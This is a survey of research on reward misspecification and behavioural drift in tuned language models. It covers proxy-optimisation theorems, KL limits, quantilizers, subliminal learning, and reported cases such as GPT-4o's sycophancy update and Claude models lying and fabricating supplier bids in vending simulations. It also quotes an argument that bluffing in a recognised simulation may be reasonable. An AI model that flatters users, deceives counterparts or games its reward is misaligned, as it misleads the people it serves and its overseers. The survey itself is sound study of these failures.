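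The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Suppose that for every utility level u, the states that satisfy the resource constraint and reach at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Then for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, utility ends up at or below u if some ignored attribute has a low enough lower bound. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

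### How general is the theorem?

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth first challenges the proviso about lower bounds. In one example, utility is x + y, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither x nor y can be negative. Optimising a proxy that counts only x gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. Utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 if the starting point is x = y = 3, but rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, if it is x = y = 2, even though the theorem's main condition holds in both cases.

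Neth's second objection is that the condition excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. If utility can't fall below some level, every state that satisfies the resource constraint has at least that utility, and the set of those states is unbounded. But a proxy can clearly do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes replacing it with a condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some attribute that the proxy ignores is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Together with the first theorem, this implies that maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. The condition is easier to judge than the original one. For a chat model, it could mean that no gain in fluency or friendliness would compensate for never correcting a false claim. But like the original theorem,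 this result describes where optimisation ends and doesn't predict how soon the losses begin.

Both results also depend on the competition for resources. In the running example, a reply can be long and correct, so rewarding length doesn't force the policy to leave out corrections. A coding agent with limited time is closer to the model, since time it spends on passing tests can't go towards making the code readable.

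*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) proves that listing every attribute doesn't remove the danger. It studies proxies that increase with everything the designer values but weigh the attributes differently. If the possible states are bounded, optimising some such proxy leads to a utility of η or less exactly when some efficient state has a utility that low. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. For example, a restaurant's managers might train an agent to value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and find that it serves as many meals as possible to customers who hate them.

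Giving an attribute too little weight can have the same effect as ignoring it. In Neth's example, optimising the proxy x + 0.05y still leads to y = 0. At that corner, raising y slightly lowers x by about 0.053 per unit of y, which is more than the proxy's weight on y. In preference tuning, a reward model fitted to few informative comparisons is likely to get such weights wrong, even if it has all the right features.

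As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows only that a harmful proxy exists. They say that estimating the probability of getting one would require assumptions about which proxies training tends to produce. For example, they also prove that in worlds described by continuous quantities, a proxy can agree with the true values almost everywhere and still have its maximum at the worst possible state. But the proof puts a thin spike at that state, and they concede that this proxy isn't a natural one.

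In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a more pessimistic conclusion about rewards that depend only on outcomes, including those learned from human choices. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed reward of this kind will cause a catastrophe, unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under the same conditions, random behaviour is safe, because bringing about an extreme outcome takes competence. They contrast such rewards with objectives that score actions directly, as imitation does.

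The proposed remedies all require some knowledge of what the proxy leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that designers can reach the best state by repeatedly updating the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most and least, while holding the others constant. Neth replies that anyone who could measure all this would hardly need a proxy. A weaker remedy is to stop optimising when outcomes get worse, which requires only a way to detect the decline, but reward scores don't show it. Lambert distinguishes this failure from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new data, because here the score measures the wrong thing and keeps improving even on new data.

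### What a KL limit does and doesn't prevent

In practice, developers' main defence is the KL penalty. A 2023 experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton shows why they need one. The experimenters used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on those labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The fall began later with larger proxies.

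A KL limit restricts how much a policy changes in total, but not which behaviours change. Raising the share of long replies from 40% to 70% takes a divergence of 0.18. A policy could instead use that divergence to change how often it agrees with false claims, to anywhere from 0.3% to 44% of them. Rare behaviours can grow by a much larger factor. With a limit of 1, a behaviour that appears in one in a million of the starting model's replies can rise to 9.5% of replies.

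Whether a policy gains much reward by concentrating its divergence from the starting model on rare behaviour depends on how extreme the scores get. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the reward as true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. They prove that if the starting model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence as small as you like.

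A policy can raise its average reward by producing extreme scores very rarely. Suppose it scores above t with probability 10/t, which adds at least 10 to its average reward if its other scores are around zero. The required divergence is roughly (10/t) ln[(10/t)/P(t)], where P(t) is the starting model's probability of scoring above t. The table compares a heavy tail with a light one.

| Threshold t | Divergence if P(t) = 1/t³ | Divergence if P(t) = e^(−t) |
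|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |

If errors in the reward produce the extreme scores, the policy gets a high average score but is no more useful than the starting model. But if the error and the true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the true utility of the best policy grows without limit as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The best one they found scored about 1.9 points above the base model's average, but producing it 1% of the time would take a divergence of 13 and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about heavy tails, at least for those models, but the encouraging theorem also requires error and utility to be independent, which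 Kwa and colleagues doubt. Dependence would explain why Gao and colleagues' policies got worse even though reward models look light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why preference tuning has worked as well as it has.

A different weakness comes from the starting model, which predicts what people would write and so only approximates them. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) begins with a simple case in which people never do a certain thing, but a cautious predictor gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence D(people‖predictor) is small, at 0.01. A tuned policy identical to the predictor has no divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes does what they never do.

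Their main theorem concerns situations that have never come up before. An ideal Bayesian predictor assigns some weight to every computable hypothesis about how people behave, and more to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis, there is a second one in which people behave the same way until some new event E happens, and then act to maximise a reward U. Until E happens, the data can't distinguish the two. If describing E, U and the switch takes Δ extra bits of program, the second hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the first one's weight. A policy that switches to maximising U when E happens therefore diverges from the predictor by at most about Δ bits.

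This bound doesn't grow with the time the policy spends pursuing the reward afterwards. If the switch takes 100 bits, the bound is about 69 in the natural units used so far. An allowance of 0.1 per reply would add up to 70 over 700 replies. More training data barely helps, because it rules out only twins whose events have already happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to happen grows extraordinarily slowly.

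Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, so the theorem may not describe them. To check this, Cohen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune an agent with a KL penalty towards Mixtral-8x7B, a 2023 language model. The base model rarely gave simple behaviours very low probability, and the agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. As a solution, they propose an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain, instead of spreading its probability over everything a person might do, but nobody can yet compute the ideal version.

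### Quantilizers

A KL limit allows rare behaviours to become much more common because it restricts only an average over everything the policy does. A stricter rule would limit how much more common each behaviour can become. Jessica Taylor proposed such a rule at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the rule with the example of an agent whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

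Taylor's *quantilizer* ranks the actions a trusted source might take by their proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how often the source takes them. With q = 0.1, it behaves as the source does in the tenth of cases where its actions have the highest proxy reward. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the source. A quantilizer with q = 0.37 has a KL divergence of 1 from its source, equal to the limit under which a one-in-a-million behaviour could reach 9.5%. Under the quantilizer, that behaviour can happen at most 2.7 times in a million.

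*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates a guarantee that follows from the cap. If the harm that the proxy misses averages k under the source, it averages at most k/q under the quantilizer. Suppose the source is the demonstrator, who agrees with 5% of false claims. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 agrees with at most 10% of them, however badly the proxy ranks the replies. At q = 0.05, the bound is 100%, so the quantilizer could agree with all of them.

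The same cap limits how much good a quantilizer can do. With q = 0.1, a brilliant answer that the source gives once in a million tries appears at most once in 100,000, as does an equally rare disaster. A quantilizer is therefore of little use to someone who wants a machine to do what no person has done.

The guarantee also assumes that the proxy can't understate an action's value by more than a fixed amount. Carey shows that if the proxy can understate the value without limit but overstate it by at most a fixed amount, either plain imitation or full optimisation has the better guarantee. If errors can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has any guarantee.

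Quantilizers are easiest to apply to single replies. Best-of-N selection has the same kind of cap on how much more likely a reply can become, because it can't select a reply more often than that reply appears among the N samples. Long tasks are harder. If a quantilizer with q = 0.9 picks each of 100 steps separately, a sequence of steps can become up to 1/0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 38,000, times as likely. To keep the cap at 1/q, the quantilizer would have to rank whole sequences, and there may be far too many to sample well.

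Carey tried quantilizers on three games using human demonstrations and deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but its reward measured only how far it leaned. Agents that maximised the flawed rewards scored highly on them and did badly at the real tasks. Quantilizers did better than those agents in all three games. On the hopping task, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation, but on a driving task and a pinball game, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey's quantilizers were neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recorded runs, so they only approximated the policies that the theorems describe.

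## Which unmeasured behaviours have drifted in released models?

Released chat models have changed in ways their developers did not intend, and since 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic have traced some of these changes to particular training decisions. Such a change can come from an *unnoticed reward*, where the reward or the training examples favoured the behaviour and nobody had checked. A behaviour that training does not directly favour or discourage can still change as a *side effect* of something rewarded, as agreement with false claims did when engineers matched only length. If the behaviour has no such link, it is *truly free*, and its rate depends on the starting model and on chance events in the training run.

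Two experiments would help distinguish a side effect of training from a behaviour that training leaves unconstrained. Engineers could edit one feature of a reply, such as a single word, and see whether the reward changes. They could also repeat the training with a different random seed, since a side effect should recur while an unconstrained behaviour may change. Developers seldom publish either experiment, so the evidence is usually indirect.

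### Goblins

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find the frequency of these words especially alarming at the time.

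With GPT-5.4, staff and users noticed a larger increase, and a second analysis found most of it in replies from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its system prompt asked for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per reply as in the rest of the output.

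The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies from reinforcement learning that contained the creature words with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the replies with creature words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. Within the Nerdy personality, then, the use of these words was unmeasured but still constrained by the reward, which favoured it although nobody had asked for it.

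The 76.2% figure shows the direction of the preference but not its size. It also doesn't show whether the reward favoured the words themselves or a playful style in which such words are common. The drift would be the same in both cases, but the remedy might differ, because a model rewarded for the style could still overuse other creature words after "goblin" was banned. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

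The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so an exact exponential tilt would have left the rate of goblins unchanged in all other replies. But as training went on, the words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. OpenAI infers that the style transferred, which is plausible because the network uses the same parameters in both cases. The goblins outside the Nerdy personality were therefore probably a side effect of the reward, though a training run without it would test this more directly.

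Later training could then teach the side effect directly. Developers reuse model-written replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy them regardless of the reward. The examples for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, even leaving out GPT-5.4's Nerdy replies. Employees who tested it in Codex noticed immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt to suppress them. People found the problem by reading replies, not through a falling benchmark score or a spike in a training metric.

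### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI could see there was a problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the system prompt late that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called that statement "relatively thin" and quoted its main admission, that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback.

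OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller explanation. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and users sometimes favour agreeable replies. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

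The running example shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward deducts 1 point for agreeing with a false claim, and each of three additions gives back 0.4 points. At β = 1, and ignoring length, the primary reward alone lowers agreement from the starting model's 18% to 7.5%. Agreement is 10.8% with any one of the additions, still below the starting model's rate, but 21.1% with all three, which is above it.

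GPT-4o's training thus rewarded sycophancy unnoticed, although the evidence is weaker than for the goblins. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison of scores. The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator compared what he claimed were the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and found changes that could have encouraged the flattery.

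In OpenAI's usual checks before the launch, offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. But OpenAI's A/B tests use measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, which were no longer held-out statistics because this feedback was now part of the reward. No launch evaluation tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results, launched the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

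OpenAI also had a section against sycophancy in its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune. But a written rule affects a model only through rewards, examples or tests that reflect it, and here they didn't reflect it well enough.

OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems, even on qualitative evidence alone. Measuring sycophancy seems to have helped. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports a lot of improvement in sycophancy from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, based on results from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, though it expresses doubt that Petri's scores mean much except relative to one another.

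### Business skills and honesty

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and reported that it was less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate or be sycophantic, as summarised in Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026). Six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, disclosed that some of Opus 4.7's training, which focused on business skills and robustness against adversarial agents, had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty". *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), which describes building datasets with such effects on purpose, reports that this side effect was discovered after deployment and that the data looked like ordinary training data.

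Anthropic gives no figure for how much dishonesty the data used to train Opus 4.7 caused. It disclosed the effect in a passage on Vending-Bench 2, an Andon Labs simulation in which a model runs a vending-machine business. Andon Labs reports in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, a more capable model with restricted access, had all engaged in deceptive business practices in the simulation. The Opus 4.7 data can't explain the other two models' deception unless they had similar training.

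Anthropic removed the data for Opus 4.8, and Andon Labs found no clear instance of the same conduct in that model. Opus 4.8 also made less money than Opus 4.7, which Anthropic attributes to it falling for scams more easily and striking worse deals. Andon Labs suggests another reason: at maximum reasoning effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it ran out of room and had to condense its records more than twice as often. It did much better at a lower reasoning effort, though still not as well as Opus 4.7.

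The removal may also have made the model more vulnerable to *prompt injection*, in which someone plants hostile instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. The *Claude Opus 4.8 system card* reports an attack success rate of 0.26% for Opus 4.8, compared with 0.07% for Opus 4.7, and strongly suspects that the missing practice against adversarial agents is responsible. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 is somewhat less robust but that its safeguards close the gap in practice.

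On most other tests of honesty, Opus 4.8 did better than its predecessor. It reported data errors in one codebase 94% of the time, compared with 74% for its predecessor. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* also reports that it was around four times less likely to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. It was no better at admitting that a reference was missing, and made the reference up in 9% of cases, compared with 8%. The two models differ in much more than one dataset, so these figures don't measure the effect of removing that dataset.

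The dishonesty looks like a side effect of training for commercial skill, but the training may have rewarded it without anyone noticing. A trader who bluffs can earn more, so training that scored profits would also have rewarded successful lies. Anthropic doesn't describe the training in enough detail to tell whether this happened.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, June 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 would lie and collude but would not commit insurance fraud. It earned less than Opus 4.7 at every level of effort, so deception does not guarantee profit. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. These results come from a simulation, and the LessWrong commentary argues that a model that recognises the simulation as a game might reasonably play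 to win, as people do when they bluff in a board game.

### Stances on contested questions

Company accounts cover only the changes that somebody noticed. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) looked for changes systematically, using 50 questions on each of 11 topics. The questions call for a judgement, such as whether to stop immigration. At many points during training, the researchers drew five replies to each question and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that each reply supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They measured drift as the change in the average probability. They tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

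Most of the change happened during supervised fine-tuning, often very early. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The model's probability of taking a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and came close to its peak within the first 9% of training steps. When they fine-tuned the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of tasks, its probability of neutrality rose by only 1 point and its probability of support rose by 15. They attribute the difference to GPT-3.5, which wrote the replies in WildChat and often refused or stayed neutral. Developers usually choose such datasets to teach a model to follow instructions, but fine-tuning rewards the model for copying everything about the replies, including their stance.

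Preference tuning usually produced smaller changes. The researchers tried three methods: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose; DPO; and SimPO, a simpler variant of DPO that doesn't compare the policy with a starting model. The table shows the changes in percentage points after training on UltraFeedback, a popular public set of comparisons.

| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, neutral | DPO, support | DPO, neutral | SimPO, support | SimPO, neutral |
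|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | −5 | +7 | −13 | +11 | −10 |
| Immigration | +11 | −10 | +2 | −12 | +18 | −17 |
| Climate change | +20 | −18 | +1 | −10 | +27 | −24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal to none. That fits some entries better than others, since one rise of 27 points is close to the 38 points that fine-tuning produced. They attribute the smaller changes to the data, where the preferred and rejected replies often differ in style or tone but take much the same stance. Such comparisons don't determine the weight on stance, and if stance were truly unconstrained, it would stay near where fine-tuning had put it. But all nine changes in neutrality are negative. Although they aren't independent, because they share the same training data, the pattern suggests a side effect of some preferred quality, perhaps directness.

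Bhatia and colleagues also tested comparisons that do differ in stance, using another model to write one supporting and one opposing reply to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supporting replies as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO didn't change it. With the labels reversed, PPO lowered support by only 2 points. They attribute PPO's small effects to its KL penalty, and they saw larger drifts when they weakened the penalty. A strong enough penalty may therefore keep a behaviour from changing even when the comparisons clearly reward it.

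### Five kinds of trustworthiness

Crowdworkers judged the replies in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons, for general helpfulness and harmlessness. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025) measured how training on about 100,000 of these comparisons affects five narrower qualities. They fine-tuned four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the preferred replies, then applied PPO or DPO to each. The table gives relative changes from the original models, averaged over the four models and both methods.

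| Quality | What the test measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Failure to recognise 983 wrong actions as wrong | 31% better |
| Toxicity | The most toxic of five continuations of a text | Negligible |
| Stereotyping | Agreement with 1,152 stereotyped statements | 150% worse |
| Truthfulness | Picking the right answer to 817 questions | 25% worse |
| Privacy | Leaking private information in conversation | 12% worse |

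Toxicity changed little overall, possibly because two opposite effects offset each other. A classifier rated 5.7% of the preferred replies and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies teaches a model to copy their remaining toxicity, while the comparisons used for PPO and DPO favour less toxic replies. Toxicity did rise slightly after fine-tuning and fall after PPO or DPO, but Li and colleagues note that these changes were probably within the margin of error.

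Stereotyping and truthfulness got worse mainly during supervised fine-tuning, which is also when stances shifted most in *Value Drifts*. Li and colleagues suggest that general-purpose preference data, especially the examples of helpfulness, make a model more likely to agree with users. Models in the stereotyping test had to say whether they agreed with each statement, and the share of yes answers rose from under 40% to over 80%.

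A habit of saying yes would also have improved the ethics score. The right answer on that test was always yes, because models had to say whether an action was against human morality and every action was. The average error rate fell from 56.8% to 38.3% with PPO and 40.3% with DPO. A side effect that made the models agree more often could therefore explain much of both the best result in the table and the worst. Adding some acceptable actions to the ethics test would show how much of the improvement was real. The loss of truthfulness needs another explanation, because the truthfulness test was multiple choice.

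These models are small and old by current standards. Li and colleagues expected similar trends in larger ones, but developers who test for such qualities can also train for them. According to the LessWrong commentary, Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged opposing perspectives on political topics 47% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 66% of the time, while refusals fell from 9.9% to 7.2%.

### Variety, vocabulary and dialect

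Some drift is visible only across many replies. A rater who sees one pair at a time may keep choosing the same joke without knowing that every other user gets it too. The average reward is a weighted sum of the policy's probabilities, but entropy, which measures variety, is not, so no score for single replies can reward variety. Only the KL penalty protects it. Optimisation therefore reduces variety as a side effect, whatever the reward. In the running example, tuning on the raters' preference for length at β = 5 made 98% of replies long, which lowers the entropy of that choice from 0.67 to about 0.1.

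*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback handled unfamiliar inputs better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, but their output was much less varied. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with the base model GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more similar to one another than essays written alone, but essays written with GPT-3 were not.

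Chat models overused certain words, such as "delve", long before the goblins. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), Juzek and Ward imitated the rating process with human participants, who systematically preferred versions of a text that contained such words. This preference is also an unnoticed reward, but it came from the raters, whereas the goblins came from a reward that OpenAI designed for one personality.

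Of these cases, dialect prejudice comes closest to being fully unconstrained by training. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models judge speakers of African American English and of Standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them of crimes in hypothetical cases. Training on human feedback did not remove these judgements, though it made the models' open statements about Black people more positive. Raters can mark down an open insult, but they rarely see the same content in two dialects, so their choices do little to change the hidden judgements left by pretraining.

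*Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) reports that tuning created disparities between English dialects and between opinions from different countries, while improving performance in several other languages. Anthropic observed similar differences in a more recent model, Opus 4.8. Its answers to contested political questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request, and its willingness to help with some sensitive requests can depend on which country it infers. Anthropic names no cause, so these differences could come from pretraining or later training.

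Efforts to reduce a bias can also overshoot. One benchmark gives a model a short passage and asks a question that invites a stereotyped answer. The *Claude Opus 4.8 system card* reports that when the passage leaves the answer open, Opus 4.8 correctly declines to choose 99.9% of the time. But when the passage supports the stereotyped answer, its accuracy is only 72%, down from 81% for Opus 4.7 and 88% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. When it gets these questions wrong, it tends to reply that the answer can't be determined, probably because its caution about stereotypes has spread to questions that the passage answers.

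## Why does training on one behaviour change others?

The rise in goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, although an exact exponential tilt would have kept it there, and training in business skills contributed to dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7. Researchers have proposed three explanations for changes like these. One is chance, since two runs of the same training can produce different models. Another is that trained and untrained behaviours share internal representations, so changing one changes the other. The third is that training moves the model towards a character it had already learned to imitate from its pretraining text. More than one explanation can apply to the same case.

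### Chance differences between training runs

A *random seed* fixes the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples and the initial values of any new weights. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on the ordinary photographs didn't reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

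D'Amour and colleagues call training *underspecified* when it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind. Identically trained copies then have different defects. A problem in the data, by contrast, would affect every copy in the same way. For example, doctors sometimes ink the skin around lesions they judge cancerous, so any classifier trained on their photographs scores better if it relies on the ink. D'Amour and colleagues also found underspecification in BERT, an early language model, after pretraining it five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to stayed between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the models varied substantially in how much they relied on stereotypes about men's and women's jobs.

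Newer models show the same pattern. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, fine-tuned a speech-transcribing language model with six seeds. On held-out recordings like those used in training, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the best model on the first test was the worst on the second. The error rate for Black speakers, the worst-served group, varied by 4.68 points. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, reduced the effect of the seed, but training three times on the same recordings didn't.

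The evidence for chat models comes mostly from small ones. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, scored from 0.73 to 0.82 for harmfulness depending on the seed. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) describes two versions of a small Turkish model that scored 80.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness but failed an identity test 30 and 59 times respectively. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), cognitive biases varied across three fine-tuning seeds somewhat more than scores on a general-knowledge test did, though averaging over the seeds revealed stable patterns. Chance also affects pretraining. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) reports that which harmful requests a safety-trained model refuses depends much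 more on the particular pretraining run than on the pretraining data. Some of the chance variation between tuned models may therefore come from their starting models.

Chance explains why runs differ, but it doesn't obviously explain why the same training would shift a behaviour in the same direction every time. It could if far more of the models that training could reach had the fault than lacked it. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore this idea in a forum post on what they call alignment drift. They suggest that an aligned model, like a warm pot in a cold room, is in an unusually specific state, so random changes will tend to make it less aligned. This applies the counting argument for maximum entropy to whole models instead of sequences of replies.

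They also give a good objection to it. Developers correct the faults they can see, so a model would have to drift into hidden misalignment, which is also a specific state. The argument then holds only if hidden misalignment is much more common than alignment among models that train equally well, and they knew of no attempt to test this. Their small experiment gave mixed results, with little drift in one model and a rise followed by a fall in another. They conclude that the hypothesis is probably false for current language models, and that most misalignment they have seen looks like a persona from pretraining or a behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded. A commenter on the post adds that a model whose fine-tuning breaks down should revert towards its base model, not towards a random set of goals.

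### A preference hidden in numbers

The clearest evidence for shared representations comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard answers containing anything but numbers and separators, and fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the rest. They never give the student the prompt about cats, but it names cats as its favourite animal more often than it did before fine-tuning.

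The effect can be large. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, the original model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers, and a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned them in 50.4%. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on data that people and language models had screened for any visible link to Ronald Reagan. The share of answers naming Reagan as its favourite leader rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, while ordinary data caused no large change. The same method failed for New York City, which the model named as its favourite place in 75.8% of answers before fine-tuning, 3.4% after training on data meant to encourage this preference, and 0.8% after training on ordinary data.

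Under an exact tilt, the student's answers about animals would not change, because it trains on number lists and the questions about animals are different prompts. To see how training on number lists can affect those answers, we have to look inside the model. At each stage of its computation, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers called *activations*. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, measured the average change that the prompt about an animal makes to the teacher's activations. This change is a *steering vector*, v, and adding it to the activations of an ordinary copy of the model can produce the same preference without the prompt.

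Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector acts just before the model scores its next token, and that the score of token t is uₜ·h, where h is the list of activations. Adding v then changes the scores by

digit: u_digit·v, and "cat": u_cat·v

If adding v helps the student predict the teacher's digits, the student will learn to add it, and this will also change the score for "cat".

Blank and colleagues found that the change in a student's activations became steadily more similar to the teacher's vector during training. In students trained on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt, the similarity stayed around 0.1 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, nearly all the transfer disappeared. Undoing the student's change along its own learned direction removed more than half of the new preference, so a single vector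 explains much but not all of the effect.

The account also helps explain which preferences transfer. Among 16 animals, preferences for the four whose vectors had no effect when added directly (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) didn't transfer through numbers either. A vector taken from one model didn't reliably help predict numbers written by another, which fits the finding that teacher and student usually have to be copies of the same model.

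Two students can match the same numbers about equally well and still differ in their preferences. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students trained with Adam, an algorithm that adjusts the step size for each parameter separately, acquired the teacher's preference. Students trained with plain gradient descent reached a similarly low loss on the numbers but did not acquire it. Another team reported that plain gradient descent can also transfer the preference with careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues couldn't replicate this. Matching a simple statistic may not prevent the transfer. Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, found that equalising one easily measured average of the teachers' numbers did not weaken the transfer.

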